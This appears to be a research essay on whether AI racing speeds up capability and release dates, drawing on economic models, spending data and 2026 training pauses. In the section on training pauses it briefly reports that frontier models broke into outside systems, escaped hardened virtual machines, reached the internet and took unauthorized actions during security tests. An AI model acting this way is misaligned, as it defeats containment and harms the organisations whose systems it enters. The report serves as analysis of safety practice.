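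The same cutoff determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk of doom, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster. When the number of firms is above the cutoff, it increases the risk. So limiting chips would delay AGI in either case, but with only a few firms it could also make AGI more dangerous.

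In the model, the race ends when a firm reaches AGI, so there is no separate release date. Given its assumptions, the model can support the claim that racing brings capabilities forward, but not that it brings their release forward.

### What changes if each rival brings its own chips

Gan drops the assumption of a fixed pool of computing power, so each added lab brings its own. With two labs, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into capability research, and the period lasts 27.7 months. With three labs it lasts 18 months, and with four it lasts 14.6, because the labs then put everything except their safety share into research.

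Three labs that agreed on a common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would take 69 months. Delay is valuable in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time and makes a catastrophe less likely. Labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole period, by more than some hurdle. Under the common rule the hurdle is r, the monthly rate at which labs discount later profits. For a racing lab it is

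Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. A racing lab requires a higher return to wait because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates and can win the prize at its rivals' expense. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month for a racing lab and 0.25 per cent under the common rule.

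The gap between 18 and 69 months depends on Gan's assumptions, so it is not an estimate of how much racing speeds up real AI development. The 18 months is an input, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The 69 months depends on an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance were 25 per cent, the best common rule would put 0.72 per cent of computing power into research, and the formula would give a period of about 48 months.

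A lab here can speed up only by moving computing power from customers to capability research, because total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do and safety research keeps its 5 per cent. Under the common rule, capability research gets 0.06 per cent of computing power and customers get almost 95 per cent.

In Gan's model, secrecy leads labs to duplicate each other's work, but it also makes a lead worth having. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would lose their reason to race and slow to the pace of the common rule. Openness could also speed up research by spreading ideas, but the model doesn't include that effect.

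Economists disagree about whether more rivals make a race more reckless. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the NBER paper's three economists, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more after that makes the players less reckless.

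### A race without a calendar

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.

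Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε improves its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But the team wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and five teams choose one fifth. The chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 80 per cent.

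The model has neither a capability date nor a release date. Its scores determine which team is first, but not how many months or years that team takes. If every team cut its safety by the same amount, the same team would win and disaster would be more likely, but we couldn't tell from the model whether AI had come any sooner.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets a team's capability as how quickly it could develop transformative AI without safety precautions. Under this interpretation, the score is a kind of speed, and skimping on safety brings AI forward. The average winning score rises from about 0.17 with two teams to 0.63 with five. Lower safety accounts for 0.30 of that increase. The best of five teams is also likely to be more capable than the best of two, so the rest of the gain in speed would come from having more teams rather than from any team hurrying.

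Armstrong and colleagues assume that a new team takes nothing from the others. In the NBER model, a new firm reduces every other firm's share, and in the real world it might leave the leader with fewer chips.

### A race in which acceleration doesn't save time

Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, model two countries that each choose either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which shifts resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still gets AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk.

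Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, each country has an expected payoff of 60 when both stay at baseline. A country that accelerates alone gets 66 and leaves its rival with 34, so both accelerate and get 50 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20 instead, accelerating alone yields only 56, and mutual restraint is stable as long as each country trusts the other to hold back.

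The "accelerated" strategy changes who wins and how dangerous the result is, but it doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. In the one-round version, one of the countries is certain to get AGI, and timing isn't modelled. In the version with many rounds, AGI has the same probability of arriving in each round, whatever the countries choose. If that probability is 20 per cent, they wait five rounds on average whether both accelerate or neither does.

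Abraham and colleagues list the fixed probability as a limitation of their model and suggest letting it rise as research accumulates. The probability would also have to rise faster when countries accelerate for the model to represent the capability claim. They also acknowledge that the payoffs combine the benefits of developing AGI with those of spreading and adopting it, so the model has no release date either. They suggest that development and adoption could be separate strategies, since the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on their widespread use.

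### Models of when to stop and when to launch

A rival can also affect how far a company goes. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop at a fixed speed until they decide to stop for good. Rivalry cannot make either firm faster, but it can make them continue past the point where a monopolist would have stopped. If a monopolist would stop after five years and two rivals after eight, the capabilities of the first five years arrive on the same dates in either case. A capability that takes seven years arrives under competition but never under monopoly, so in this model there is no number of months by which racing brought it forward.

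Other models are closer to the claim that racing brings release forward. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two players' technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, they either build and use the technology or wait until they understand it better. A player in a hurry sooner uses what it knows, or chooses a more capable version that it understands less well, but it does not learn faster. Building and using the technology are still a single decision, so there is no time to test between them.

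*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also concerns the timing of deployment. In its account, a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, so its size cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, and a worse catastrophe does not slow them down. Even if that is right, it is little evidence of how soon a developer could have a system to deploy.

Of these models, only *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the other model by Fudenberg and Koh, includes both the capability date and the deployment date. The lag between them is fixed, so racing moves both by the same amount. For the model to cover cuts in testing as well, firms in the model would have to choose the lag as well as the speed.

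## What evidence is there that racing has brought capabilities forward?

The economic models show how rivalry could bring capabilities forward, but they rely on assumed values for most of the quantities that matter. Rivalry has had this effect in practice only if it made developers spend more than they otherwise would have, the extra money made some capability exist sooner, and higher prices, duplicated work and secrecy did not cancel the gain. Nobody can observe the same industry with less rivalry, so the evidence for each of these conditions is indirect.

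### Did rivalry raise spending?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together put more than $210 billion into buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That was 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and 84 per cent of what they had spent in the whole of 2024. Their forecasts for 2026 also rose during the year:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
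|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| **Google** | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| **Meta** | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Microsoft** | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| **Total** | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total for 2026 is nearly three times the 2024 figure. These companies spend some of it on data centres for ordinary cloud customers rather than on frontier models.

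Expected profit could explain much of the increase in spending without any race, because a company with no rivals would also build data centres if its customers wanted more than it could supply. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth in October as demand for AI surged, according to Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, called the demand "hot" and the spending "monstrous". Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

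Executives have also cited fear of falling behind as a reason to invest. On an earnings call in July 2024, Pichai said that the risk of investing too little was much greater for Google than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Bloomberg that month that a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. Both men were defending heavy spending to investors, so their statements are only moderate evidence of what drove the decisions.

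An email that was not meant for the public is better evidence. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that Microsoft was years behind Google in large-scale machine learning. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month. The email became public only in 2024, through the US government's antitrust case against Google. It shows rivalry affecting one investment, though a tiny one by 2026 standards.

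Rivalry and profit are hard to separate as motives because a company often has to beat its rivals to make a profit. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and writes that frontier developers can earn a return on that spending only by outpacing competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to sell shares to the public, also needed better and better models to justify their valuations. But a monopolist seeking a high share price would face some of that pressure too.

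*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reconstructs how much computing power OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025, partly from the company's tax filings. Usage grew by roughly the same percentage each year, with no acceleration after 2022. If the rivalry that followed ChatGPT had made OpenAI expand faster, growth should have picked up then. This is rough evidence, because the data are sparse and converting dollars to computing power involved some guesswork. Rivalry may also have prevented a slowdown that would otherwise have come, since the same percentage growth gets harder to sustain as the bills get larger.

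Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic wrote that it would expect these figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, but did not say by how much.

### Did the extra spending move capability dates?

Whitfill and colleagues went on to model how computing power affects an AI system's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system can complete with a given reliability. They write the horizon, Y, as a function of training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A:

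Y = F(AC)

Efficiency improves as researchers run experiments, which use computing power E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. More chips therefore help in two ways, by allowing larger training runs and by speeding up the search for better methods. Since time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of time horizons.

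They then applied this to OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay when AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50 per cent reliability, from 2029 on the old trend to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

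The same reasoning can run in reverse, to estimate how much time racing saves. In the earlier example, rivalry raised the growth of computing power from 3-fold to 4-fold a year, and a wait of 5.5 years fell to 5.0. That assumed efficiency would improve at the same rate either way. If efficiency depends on computing power as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the wait without racing would have been

5.0 × ln 4 / ln 3 = 6.3 years

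Racing then saves about 16 months instead of six.

Whitfill and colleagues studied two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods to train models of several sizes. Time horizons rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and one common slope accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation within the families. This is good evidence that a larger training run gives a better model, but the researchers did not test whether more computing power produces better methods.

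That second step is also the more doubtful one, because the main model leaves out both human and AI researchers. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power would then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. AI researchers could make a large difference, because a developer could get more of them without hiring anyone, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only until AI starts speeding up its own development in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon trend, predicted a milder effect, with limits on computing power slowing the trend "somewhat" and extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

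The forecast dates already look too late. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that Mythos could complete tasks of around 40 hours half the time. A working month is about 170 hours, or about two doublings more. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach that length around the middle of 2027. This suggests that something other than OpenAI's old rate of spending has been pushing time horizons up, though it doesn't refute the proportional relationship, since computing power may also have grown faster than expected.

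### How much of the progress came from better algorithms?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then separated the effect of training compute, F, from everything else:

capability = k ln F + b

In this equation k measures how much a bigger training run helps and b measures the quality of the methods. From three families of Llama models they estimated k at 0.168 on average. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with less computing power, by a factor of

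exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The best models gained 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods would have produced slightly more than half of that progress even if training compute had not grown. The remaining quarter of a unit corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate of 4- to 5-fold.

The share of progress that came from better methods is very uncertain. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains based on the three Llama families range from none to 50-fold, so better methods could account for less than a fifth of the progress or nearly all of it. The central estimate is 4-fold for the Llama 2 models and 20-fold for the Llama 3.1 models, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain.

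Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold a year, but for models that match a capability somebody has already reached. That gain affects how soon followers reach a capability, not when the leader does. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combined, these gains come to only about 1.9-fold a year.

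The figure may be low partly because some methods help much more in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If some methods do work this way, part of the algorithmic progress that researchers measure would exist only because developers also bought more chips. The Patel and Han experiments also left out post-training and the companies' secret methods, which could also explain the low figure.

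Anthropic gives algorithms the larger role. Its co-founder Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said much the same on social media, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that this figure includes post-training as well as pre-training. A commenter there replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

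If Kaplan is right, racing can't have brought most of Claude's recent abilities forward just by increasing spending on bigger training runs. But it could have done so by increasing spending on research. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and training the final model may use only a small part of it. Whitfill and colleagues assume a tenth in one calculation.

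Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research compute with the same labour makes progress about 37 per cent faster. Tadepalli argues that, after accounting for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, AI's own contribution explains less than half of the company's recent acceleration, not the 80 per cent METR had guessed. If so, more of the acceleration came from compute, which companies can buy. But Tadepalli expects this growth in compute because AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive and so made more experiments worth running, which would be a reason to buy chips even without a competitor.

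Google DeepMind's statements about whether AI is speeding up its progress seem to conflict. In October 2026 Decrypt reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

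Both statements can be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could contribute a great deal while the overall pace stayed the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent work in mind. The October report contains the most useful detail for the capability claim. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. It did not credit rivalry, though rivalry may have led Google to commit those resources.

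### Did losses elsewhere cancel the gain?

Some of the money has probably gone into higher prices instead of more computing power. According to Todd, the price of computing power used to fall by about 30 per cent a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30 per cent in four months. A buyer who spends 84 per cent more at prices 30 per cent higher gets only about 42 per cent more computing power. Supply has also limited what companies can buy. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

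The price rise could have causes other than rivalry. Todd suggests that prices would also go up if better models made each chip more valuable, which would happen even with only one developer.

There is less evidence on secrecy and duplicated work. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up after adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's speedup came about a year after OpenAI's. Open publication might have shortened that gap. But because OpenAI was ahead at the time, this would have brought the leading capabilities forward only if Anthropic had then added something OpenAI lacked.

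The leading companies are otherwise close together. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress. Secrecy evidently does not hold rivals back for long. The companies may be learning from each other, or they may be making the same discoveries separately. Rivalry would waste effort in the second case but not in the first, and the scores don't show which is happening.

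### How far did ChatGPT speed things up?

The most explicit attempt at a counterfactual comes from an early 2023 discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post by Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He thought this amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

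Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an effect because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. On this view, ChatGPT mostly caused investors to act earlier, so its effect depends on how many dollars it moved forward and by how much time. He also objected that if every important event in AI got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

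Habryka defended the $10 billion figure with a rough calculation. Total investment in AI in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion, and successful products might account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation in it. The figure would then be 8 to 20 per cent of the variation due to products. Another commenter thought the totals were inflated, since four large companies could hardly put $50 billion each to use so quickly. Christiano conceded part of the statistical point. Because independent effects partly cancel, a hundred events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

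Christiano was willing to accept an increase of $10 billion, which was only 2 to 5 per cent of the total. He guessed that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, and that a single year's increase would bring it forward by less than a week. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the formula for a one-time increase in computing power gives two to six days. Overall, Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

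Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as effective, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than that. In a later comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after an analyst estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

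Investment has since grown by far more than either of them discussed. The four large technology companies expect to spend roughly $480 billion more in 2026 than they did in 2024. If ChatGPT caused even a tenth of that increase, the $10 billion figure was much too low.

Christiano's argument about timing still limits how far ChatGPT could have brought AGI forward, however large the boom became. OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom, then ChatGPT started it fifteen weeks early and brought AGI forward by at most about that much, which is close to the top of Habryka's original range. The limit does not hold if GPT-4 alone would have impressed fewer people. One commenter thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because of its free and convenient chat interface, which OpenAI might not have offered with GPT-4.

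These figures cover only one launch, so the total effect of rivalry could be larger. They also include effects unrelated to rivalry, because ChatGPT both frightened Google and showed companies that chatbots had customers.

### A measured race in structural biology

Economists have measured the effects of racing more directly in structural biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who compete to be the first to publish a protein's structure. Scientists deposit these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives each one objective quality scores. Structures that had looked more promising beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality.

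Promising proteins might differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with racing, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. These scientists did not rush promising structures or do them poorly to the same degree, which suggests that competition was the cause. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

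This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything we have for AI, but it is unclear which claim about AI it supports. In the model that Hill and Stein tested, scientists decide how long to let a project mature, and they give up quality to lower the risk that somebody else publishes first. The same result arrives earlier, but in a rougher form. That resembles a company cutting its tests at least as much as a company building a new ability sooner. The work of repairing bad structures could also cancel out some of the time saved.

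The stakes also differ. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost these races were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, and that the winner did not take everything. AI companies may expect a far larger prize for being first and so hurry more. Competition over a protein also does not draw hundreds of billions of dollars into new laboratories, and such investment is the main way that racing might have sped up AI.

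### Why a rising trend cannot settle the matter

AI capabilities began improving faster in April 2024, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. That was seventeen months after ChatGPT's release, about long enough for new investment to start producing better models. But we can't tell from the chart whether investment driven by rivalry funded the research behind those models or OpenAI would have done it anyway.

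A capability index can't show by itself whether racing brought capabilities forward, because it doesn't measure how fast they would have improved without rivalry. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. If it would have risen by 12 without rivalry, racing sped up progress. If it would have risen by 15, racing made no difference, and if it would have risen by 17, racing slowed progress, perhaps because rivals wasted chips and hid discoveries from each other.

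A steady capability trend, such as Google DeepMind's, is no easier to interpret than one that bends. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so a developer may have to multiply its spending every year to keep its score rising steadily. Google DeepMind's trend is therefore consistent with spending having had a large effect, and also with rivalry having had no effect.

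Some apparent accelerations are not real. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. Todd considered chance, an unusually large training run, improvements in general agentic skills and faster research with AI's help as explanations for the jump at Mythos, and found chance and the large training run the most plausible. A large training run could be a response to rivals, but it could also bring forward progress that Anthropic would have made with its next model.

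Companies' internal records could provide more direct evidence that racing has brought a capability forward. They might show that a developer changed its budget and schedule for a model soon after a rival's launch, then finished the model ahead of the old schedule. No company has published such records.

### How strong is each part of the case?

| What must be true | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
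| **Rivalry raised spending** | Moderate | Strong demand would also have raised spending, and nobody has separated the two |
| **The extra spending brought capability dates forward** | Fairly strong on direction, weak on size | The effect of computing power on research is mostly an assumption, and estimates of efficiency gains vary enormously |
| **Losses elsewhere did not cancel the gain** | Weak | Prices did rise, and nobody has measured the cost of secrecy or duplicated work |

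## What happens to each date when developers slow down?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately slowed down, withholding some finished models from the public and stopping some training. Withholding a finished model should delay its release without changing its capability date, while stopping training should delay the capability itself. Neither company had fewer rivals than before, so these slowdowns can't be used to measure how much competition speeds anything up, but they do provide a rough test of whether one date can move without the other.

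### Finished models that stayed inside

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. The company said the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. Anthropic's own staff still used it in their work, and the people building its successor had access to it.

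It also gave the model two release dates. A few organisations outside Anthropic could use the model from April, which is the release date in the strict sense, but ordinary customers had to wait longer for the same abilities. A chart that places Mythos Preview in April therefore shows only what those few organisations could do then.

In an August risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the model appeared stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described the improvement as noticeable, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company was not slowing development broadly.

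Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them, so Model 2 may not be a case of restraint. The release lag also applies to an ability rather than a particular model. If Anthropic later sells another model that can do the same things, the lag ends that day, even if Model 2 is never released.

A company can keep a model from every customer and still use it to build the next one, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Withholding a model can even make later capabilities arrive sooner, because the chips that would have served customers can go to research, as in Gan's simulation. Anthropic had plenty of other models to serve, so any such gain was probably small.

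OpenAI's delay of Astra affected internal work more. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that preliminary evidence suggested the upcoming model might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" at that level until strong safeguards were in place, so the threshold covers development as well as release. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* said that OpenAI locked Astra down and took extra precautions, but that Altman still meant to push for a release soon.

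According to 第一财经's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026), a brief report from a Chinese financial outlet, OpenAI had already stopped frontier models in its research cluster from doing work that might involve running code. So OpenAI limited some internal use as well as delaying the launch, whereas Anthropic kept using Model 2 internally.

On 22 November, OpenAI published a chart of its pretraining losses that ran as far as GPT-6.2 Astra, and 机器之心 describes only one further model as unreleased. At least one version of Astra had therefore come out within about three months of the August announcement.

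The next delays could be longer. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some staff want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

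These sources are good evidence of the debate, but they don't establish how many employees hold each view or what executives will decide. Meanwhile, both companies kept using the models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders could read the results weeks or months before they could use models of that strength, if they ever can.

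### The training pauses

Both companies stopped some training in summer 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Press accounts differ on how much stopped and for how long. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that the company had paused "frontier training efforts" and moved resources towards safety.

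On 18 August, OpenAI announced two pauses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest deployment models, which it was preparing for customers. It also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run on hold, with no end date, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. According to 第一财经, OpenAI was holding the large run until it finished checking the run's safety.

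OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, discusses resuming frontier training with stronger defences. The company had built an offline environment for training and testing, then had its strongest models attack it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. If OpenAI restarted its largest run around that date, the run had been on hold for at least nine weeks.

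On 31 August, Anthropic described its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) pointed out that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

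Nolan compares Anthropic's "several weeks" with two weeks at OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's pause look longer. But the two-week figure leaves out OpenAI's largest run, which was still on hold or had only just restarted when the article appeared. A fair comparison would use the same kind of training at both companies.

Anthropic slowed down a second time in the autumn, and the press disagreed about whether it had delayed training or release. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported a training delay of at least six weeks. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported a pause in general releases. Anthropic could have done both, but the training delay has more support, because a spokesperson had told Mills a week earlier that the company had delayed pre-training for a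 recent model to improve security.

AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), a summary of several news reports, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January so that it could fix newly recognised security problems, replace some components from outside suppliers, and improve alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

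| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| **OpenAI, summer and autumn** | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At least nine weeks, if it restarted in late October | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Use of Mythos 5 and Model 2 inside the company |
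| **Anthropic, from November** | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research and development projects |

### Did the pauses delay any capability?

A company can delay a training run by six weeks without falling six weeks behind. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that computing power grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 6-fold. If research continues at full speed during the delay, methods improve by a factor of 6^(6/52), or about 1.23, and new chips raise computing power by a factor of 4^(6/52), or about 1.17. The delayed model then starts with about 1.44 times the effective compute it would have had in November.

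If a company delays a training run by six weeks but continues its research, the abilities the original model would have had arrive six weeks late. But the delayed model is also better by six weeks of normal progress, and the next one may be on time. Every later capability would slip by six weeks only if the company stopped its research too. In practice, the delay to later capabilities is probably between zero and six weeks, because a large run teaches researchers things that small ones can't, and a company may not be able to fit every new method or chip into a run it has already planned.

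The effect also depends on which staff the company moves to safety work. Nolan reports that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security since April, which would mostly slow the work of turning models into products. AiSeek cites a TechCrunch report that more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the autumn. If many of them had been working on new models, the move would delay capabilities more than the change of date alone.

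Anthropic kept producing stronger models through the summer and autumn, including the three unreleased ones on its loss chart. Development therefore didn't stop completely, but the summer pause might have delayed these models by a few weeks.

The usual measures of progress are too imprecise to settle this. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and six weeks is about 12 per cent. Losing six weeks of progress in a year would reduce METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.9 to about 1.7, which is well inside the estimate's confidence interval.

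The nine-week delay to OpenAI's largest run is the most likely case of a slowdown making a capability arrive late. Reinforcement learning had produced large gains in earlier models, such as the step from GPT-4o to o1, and nine weeks is long compared with the few months between major models. But OpenAI could develop its methods on smaller runs during the delay, and the industry-wide date for a capability would have moved only if no other company reached it first.

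The pauses probably delayed some individual models by several weeks, but there is no sign that they changed the longer trend. The result is clearer for the withheld models, because companies postponed or cancelled their releases while already having the capabilities and, in some cases, using them to build more.

### Proposals that would delay releases

People who want AI to slow down have proposed rules that would affect the capability date, the deployment date or both. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system modelled on aviation safety. Developers would have to submit models above a threshold of computing power to qualified outside testers. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The government could block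 deployment if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei cited Mythos Preview as proof that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

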